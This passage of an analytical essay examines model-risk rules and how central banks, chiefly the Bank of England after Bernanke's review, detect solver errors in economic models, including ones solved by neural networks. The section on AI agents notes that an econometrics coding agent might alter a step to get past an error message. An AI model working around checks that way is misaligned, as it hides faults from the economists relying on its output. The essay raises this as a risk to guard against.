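The 2011 guidance covered this situation by advising banks what to do when a validation tool is unavailable. The bank would tell its senior managers that nobody can score the scenario against events, limit the model to uses for which other evidence exists, and run a second model alongside it. SR 26-2 instead allows outcomes analysis to include tests made during development. A bank could then satisfy the wording by presenting low residuals as its outcomes analysis, without comparing the model with real outcomes. For a "what if" simulation, the accuracy tests a bank can run are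 those described earlier for the growth model, but none of the three texts mentions them.

### Whom the rules bind

All three texts address private financial institutions. The US guidance is for banking organisations and, by its own terms, is not enforceable even against them. The British principles apply to firms with permission to use internal models, and the Canadian guideline will apply to federally regulated institutions. None of the texts covers the models central banks use for their own monetary policy, although these would easily meet all three definitions of a model.

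The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England therefore, oddly, write model-risk rules for others that don't apply to their own large economic models. The letter by Breeden and Woods also treats the two separately. It discusses the model-risk principles as part of the supervision of firms, and mentions in a different passage that the Bank itself uses AI to help forecast GDP growth.

Under SS1/23, a London bank that used the HANK model in its stress test would have to list the model in an inventory, have it independently validated and make a senior manager responsible for the bank's model-risk framework. SS1/23 would require none of this if the Bank of England's economists ran the same code to advise on interest rates, and any checks would depend on the Bank's internal rules.

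## How central banks check the models behind their own decisions

Supervisors' model-risk rules don't bind central banks, so a central bank has to rely on internal work or outside criticism to find solver errors in its models. The Bank of England's process is unusually well documented. In July 2023 its governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024) draws on about 60 interviews and three weeks at the Bank before the interest rate decision of November 2023.

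### From a model run to a vote

The Bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) votes on the interest rate eight times a year. Every quarter it also publishes a three-year forecast, which the members and staff build over five to six weeks. The first two columns follow Bernanke's description, and the third is an inference from how each step works.

| When | What happens | Chance of catching a solver error |
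|---|---|---|
| About five weeks before publication | Staff update the last forecast and fix the current and next quarters with short-term methods | Low, because these methods override the model in both quarters |
| Staff meetings after that | Staff fill in the rest of the three years and discuss adjustments | Good if someone asks why a response looks odd, poor if an adjustment offsets it |
| Three to four weeks before the policy meeting | MPC members see the provisional forecast and question its assumptions | Only for errors large enough to look implausible |
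| The following meetings | Staff present analyses of particular issues, including policy strategy | Best, if staff solve the same model with a second method |
| About a week before the policy meeting | The MPC discusses the near-final forecast and then approves it | Low, because little time is left for a new solution |
| Friday to Wednesday | The MPC deliberates and votes | Very low, unless a briefing reports the solver's accuracy |
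| Thursday | The Bank publishes the decision, forecast and minutes | Low, because outsiders would need the code and the adjustments |

The short-term methods in the first step include adding up separate price forecasts for different goods and services. They cover the first two quarters of the forecast, so an error in the structural model can't show up until outcomes for the third quarter arrive. Its effect on policy would come later still. The Bank of England (2024) notes in its response to the review that interest rates affect inflation more over the following one or two years than in the very near term.

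Some solver errors cancel because staff start from the last forecast. Suppose a solver always puts inflation 0.3 points too low. It gives 1.9 percent before an energy price rise and 2.4 percent after it, while the true solutions are 2.2 and 2.7. Staff who add only the model's response to the news add 0.5 points, which is correct. But if the solver is accurate before the shock and 0.3 points too low after it, they add only 0.2 points. A network is prone to this second kind of error when the shock is large.

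By the time of the review, the Bank's core structural model, a DSGE model called COMPASS, had already lost much of its influence. The Bank has used COMPASS since the end of 2011. *The Bank of England's forecasting platform* (Burgess, Fernandez-Corugedo and colleagues, 2013) presented it together with a suite of other models that fill gaps in its economics and provide cross-checks. By the review, staff had switched to a more detailed semi-structural model to predict the effects of interest rate changes. They used COMPASS mainly to combine the results of other models with human judgement and to keep the accounts consistent, so an error in its solution would have had a limited effect on the forecast.

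### Adjustments that hide an error

Bernanke writes that no central bank relies entirely on models, and that judgement sometimes dominates a forecast. For example, members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee concluded that high inflation was raising wages by more and for longer than the models implied, so they adjusted the forecasts for wages and inflation. The Bank typically adds the adjustments from each forecast round to those from earlier rounds.

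Such adjustments can correct a solver error that nobody has noticed. Suppose a model's true solution puts inflation at 2.6 percent in two years, but the solver returns 2.3. Staff think this looks low and add 0.3 points, which they attribute to wages, so the published forecast is right. A year later someone retrains the network, and it correctly returns 2.6. If staff still add the 0.3 points, the forecast becomes 2.9 percent, and a central bank following a rule with a coefficient of 1.5 on inflation would set its interest rate 0.45 points too high.

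The Bank's staff record their adjustments, but if they give wages as the reason, nobody reading the record would think to check the solver. It would help to follow one of Bernanke's recommendations, which is for staff to examine variables whose forecasts consistently depend on judgement rather than models. A variable that needs the same adjustment every quarter is a good place to look for solver error. Staff could solve the model again with a more accurate method and see whether the adjustment is still needed.

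Judgement can also protect a bank from a bad solution, because a committee may refuse to believe it. Kourentzes and Fildes (2026) describe central bank decisions as "hardly algorithmic" in *Beyond the numbers*, their commentary on the review. This protection is strongest when policymakers can compare the result with past experience. It is weak for a large tariff or a long spell at the lower bound, where an accurate solution may look as strange as a wrong one.

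### What Bernanke found

Bernanke praised the staff and found that the Bank's recent forecasts had been about as accurate as those of other central banks. The most serious problems were in the tools:

- Some important software was out of date, and simple tasks such as finding a data series or drawing a chart often took several extra steps.
- Staff did not adequately maintain many of the models, which means updating them, re-estimating them and testing them under unusual scenarios.
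- Model results did not always flow automatically to where staff needed them, so people often transferred them by hand.
- Years of makeshift fixes had made the whole system unwieldy.

Manual transfers are a separate risk, as JPMorgan's copying between spreadsheets showed, because someone can copy an accurate solver's result into the wrong row. The unwieldy system also made it harder for staff to run alternative scenarios or learn from past errors. Those tasks require rerunning models under different assumptions, as does searching for solver errors. Staff who need every available hour for the next forecast are unlikely to solve a model twice to check whether the answers agree.

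Bernanke's 12 recommendations to the Bank include having dedicated staff maintain its models, replacing COMPASS or at least revising it thoroughly, increasing automation, and regularly analysing forecast errors. None mentions the accuracy of numerical solutions. Regular stress tests could still expose a bad solution if staff checked the residuals as well as whether the results seemed plausible.

Bernanke also recommended that the Bank publish alternative scenarios alongside its central forecast and drop its fan charts, which show a range of likely outcomes around the forecast. Publishing scenarios would make solver accuracy more important, because a scenario about an energy crisis, for example, takes the model far from familiar conditions. The central forecast usually stays near those conditions, and forecasters use judgement to keep it there.

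David Aikman of King's Business School raised a related doubt in Aikman and Barwell's *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of reactions from economists who follow the Bank. He asked whether the Bank's models could be relied on to show how the economy would behave in a scenario. The Bank had based its fan charts on past forecast errors and the MPC's judgement, not on its macroeconomic model. Aikman also pointed out that anyone could check over a long period whether inflation had stayed within the fan charts' bands as often as it should. It is unclear how anyone could check a set of scenarios this way.

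### What the Bank had changed by 2026

The Bank accepted all 12 recommendations in April 2024 and said it was already working on a new version of COMPASS and a new semi-structural model. In June 2025 it published the revised model in Albuquerque, Chan and colleagues' *Decompositions, forecasts and scenarios from an estimated DSGE model* (2025). This was the first in a series of technical papers in which staff document the models behind monetary policy.

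Outside economists now discuss these papers with the staff. The Bank of England's *The inaugural Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy Forum* (2025) reports that participants in the first meeting considered four of them. The University of Leeds hosted the next meeting, which the Bank describes in *The second Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy Forum*. Publication gives outsiders something specific to criticise, but to check a solver they would also need the full equations, the parameter values and preferably the code. They also can't force the Bank to act on what they find.

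The Bank of England published its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), the first of a planned series, in January 2026. It tests whether the MPC's forecasts were accurate, whether they tended to miss in the same direction, and whether they made good use of the available information. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) explains the methods, and the Bank has released the software for anyone to use. The program compares the published forecasts with those from simple statistical models and with a forecast from the improved COMPASS made without human adjustments.

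Abiry and colleagues list several sources of forecast error: unforeseeable shocks, a badly specified model, wrong assumptions about inputs such as energy prices, and badly judged adjustments. They do not list solver error. An analyst using these categories would probably attribute a solver error to the model's specification and change equations that were correct.

Forecast scores are also too blunt to reveal a solver error of ordinary size. The usual measure is the root mean squared error, a typical error that gives large misses extra weight. For inflation one year ahead, Bernanke reports 0.64 percentage points for the Bank in 2015–19 and 4.60 from the second quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2023. Suppose that the solver had added an error of 0.3 points to every forecast, unrelated to the other errors. The scores would have become

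$$\sqrt{0.64^2+0.3^2}\approx 0.71 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{4.60^2+0.3^2}\approx 4.61$$

In calm years, someone might notice the increase, but it would be invisible in turbulent years, when the solver is most likely to be inaccurate.

The mechanical COMPASS forecast suggests a better test. If a bank used a network to solve its core model, staff could also run the same model on the same data with an older solver and store both forecasts each quarter. They could compare the two immediately, without waiting for inflation data. Staff would still have to find out which solver was wrong, but they would know that the difference did not come from the economics, the data or the committee's judgement.

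### Several models side by side

Central banks protect themselves against the weaknesses of any one model mainly by using many. The ECB's slide deck *Central banking models in times of uncertainty* (May 2026) states that the bank does not aim to build a model that includes everything and instead maintains a suite of models for complementary purposes. Ciccarelli and Kornprobst write that ECB staff use structural, sectoral and heterogeneous-agent models side by side. They argue that each has blind spots, but that combining them gives a clearer picture.

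Comparing several models is a sensible defence against bad economic assumptions. It also catches gross solver errors, such as a projection of 12 percent inflation when every other model gives about 3. It is much less useful for moderate errors, because the models' projections are expected to differ. Suppose five models put next year's inflation at 1.9, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.9 percent. If the model at 2.2 should have returned 2.5, the five numbers look plausible both before and after the correction.

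A surprising result from a network-solved model is even harder to judge by comparing it with results from other models. If the other models are linear, their results may all differ from the network's because they all leave out the same nonlinear effects. Staff who trusted the majority would then reject the one accurate solution. To distinguish solver error from differences in economics, staff have to run a separate comparison in which they keep the equations fixed and change only the solver, as Lindé and Trabandt did for the fiscal multiplier.

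External reviewers can ask for such a comparison when forecasters are too busy to make one. The Czech National Bank, like the Bank of England, has opened its analytical and modelling framework for monetary policy to external review. Besides interviews and forecast records, reviewers of a model solved by a neural network would need to be able to run the model, and at least one of them would have to write an independent version of its equations.

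### Forecasts that data can score

Central banks already use machine learning in ways that are easier to check than a solver, such as nowcasting, which means estimating GDP for the current quarter before official figures exist. The question in the title of the Czech National Bank's *How accurate are AI models at nowcasting GDP?* has a numerical answer, because statisticians eventually publish GDP. Staff can compare the average error of the AI models with that of human economists over the same quarters, even if they don't understand how the networks produce their estimates.

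The ECB also uses machine learning to estimate the risks around its inflation forecast. An ECB blog post, republished by the business association EACCNY, describes a tool based on a quantile regression forest. The forest is a set of decision trees, each of which groups past periods with similar economic conditions. The tool estimates today's risks from how widely inflation varied in the periods most like the present.

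A central bank can also test probabilities, though this takes longer than scoring a single forecast. If the tool repeatedly gives a 10 percent chance that inflation will exceed some level, inflation should exceed that level in about five of 50 independent cases. If it did so in 20 of them, that would show that the tool understates the risk.

Simulated policy changes, like commercial banks' stress tests, don't produce a record of predictions that can be compared with outcomes. A central bank's good record in nowcasting is therefore no evidence that its solver is accurate, even if both use neural networks.

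### Accountability when AI contributes to the analysis

Much of what central bankers and their critics wrote about AI in 2026 concerned problems other than how central banks check their models. *AI and monetary policy* (Lane, 2026), a speech delivered in July on behalf of ECB Executive Board member Philip Lane, considers how AI could affect productivity, investment, energy prices and the natural rate of interest. It doesn't discuss the ECB's own use of AI or how the ECB solves its models.

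Some of Lane's questions nevertheless depend on a good solver. Lane notes that an AI investment boom may have multiple equilibria. Optimism could be self-fulfilling because it raises investment, and a loss of confidence could then trigger a crash. A linear solution around one steady state can't describe a jump between two equilibria. A network could in principle represent both, but training may find only one, as the gradual introduction of the lower bound in the HANK model showed. An ECB economist simulating such a boom would need to report which equilibrium the solver had selected and why.

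Accountability is the subject of Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, an essay for the political science blog The Loop. Mustacchi argues that keeping the final decision in human hands is not enough, because AI can influence which trends, scenarios and risks policymakers consider in the first place. When AI plays a material part in an analysis, the bank should therefore be able to reconstruct five things:

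- what the system produced
- who reviewed it
- what limitations they identified
- whether anyone questioned or overrode the result
- who took responsibility for using it

The essay's examples are data analysis and machine-learning forecasts, but the list also works well for solvers. For a scenario solved with a neural network, the record would include the weights, residuals and training range that a commercial bank's validator would also need. A deputy governor who can't be expected to assess a loss function can still reasonably ask whether another solver's result had the same sign.

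A complete record would make an error much easier to trace, but it would not guarantee a correct result. Three named people can sign off on a simulation whose code contains a mistyped equation. For a solver, the most useful entry would be the result of an independent calculation, because the other entries describe only how people handled the original one.

### AI agents that run the econometrics

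AI can also carry out the analysis itself. *MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, November 2026), a BIS working paper, introduces a research assistant for central bank economists. It uses an ordinary AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs code to complete a task. The agent reads plain-text files that describe how to carry out an analysis, and it has a verified dictionary of standard model specifications and a library of tested reference material.

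An agent that takes its specification from a verified entry is less likely to use a mistyped equation, like the one in the grain household's code. An economist can also read the plain-text instructions.

But even with verified components, the agent could choose a specification that is correct in general but unsuitable for the country's data, or change a step to get past an error message. If a standard specification lacks a feature that the bank's model needs, the agent would have to write that part without a verified template. A mistake in the dictionary would be the hardest to notice, because users would have good reason to trust the dictionary.

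An economist can test such an agent on simulated data with known parameters, as long as separate code generates the data. Otherwise, the same faulty specification could be in both the data and the agent's analysis, and the test might not reveal it. The agent's stated purpose is econometric analysis, or estimating relationships from data, so passing this test would not by itself show that a structural model's decision rules are accurate.

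### Have network-solved models influenced interest rates?

There is little public evidence that models solved by neural networks inform central bank decisions. Ciccarelli and Kornprobst write that the ECB's investments in modelling feed into the projections and scenarios that inform policy decisions, and in a footnote they credit deep learning with helping to make HANK models practical. They don't say that a neural network solved any of the models behind those projections, or name a decision that such a model influenced. The Bank of England's list of *Macro Technical Papers* includes five from 2025, on subjects such as nowcasting, statistical models and optimal policy. None has neural networks in its title. The network-solved versions of ToTEM, the HANK model and the tariff model are all research by economists with links to central banks.

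None of this is a documented case of a network-solved model affecting an interest rate decision. One could still have occurred, because an internal simulation can influence a discussion without appearing in the published forecast. When Bernanke gave evidence to a House of Commons committee, its chair noted that the MPC usually waits eight years before publishing transcripts of its meetings. Bernanke had attended an entire policy round but had neither seen nor requested transcripts. If MPC members discussed such a simulation in 2026, the public might not learn of it until 2034.

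Central banks could easily name the solver whenever they publish a scenario from a structural model. Readers would then know whether a surprising result came from a linear approximation, a perfect-foresight path or a neural network, and which errors to look for.

### The same mistake at several central banks

If several central banks adopted the same solver code, they could all make the same mistake. This has not been observed with neural networks. In the nearest precedent, different researchers reached the same spurious welfare rankings because they all used linear solutions.

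Sharing code also has the advantage that more people can inspect it. Suppose a program contains an error, and a careful review has an 80 percent chance of finding it. If five central banks each review the program independently, the chance that all of them miss the error is $0.2^5$, or about 0.03 percent. If four of them rely on the fifth bank's review, the chance is 20 percent. To be independent, the reviews also have to use different tests and separately written equations.

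Comparing forecasts between institutions would be a poor safeguard. Bernanke found that the Bank of England's errors in forecasting inflation a year ahead had a correlation of 0.97 with those of private forecasters, and that central banks' errors were also large and correlated. This was mainly because the same global shocks had hit everyone, although Bernanke added that any deficiencies in methods were probably common to central banks in general. When forecasts are already wrong in similar ways, an additional error from shared code would not stand out. A bank might even take its peers' similar projections as confirmation of its own.

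Central banks could share a test model's equations and parameters, along with a few severe scenarios, and have each team solve it with its own code. They would need to exchange the full paths of inflation, output and interest rates, since solutions with similar averages can still differ in crisis quarters. If one team found that the currency depreciated after a large tariff and another found that it appreciated, both would know that at least one solution was wrong before either result reached a rate-setting committee.
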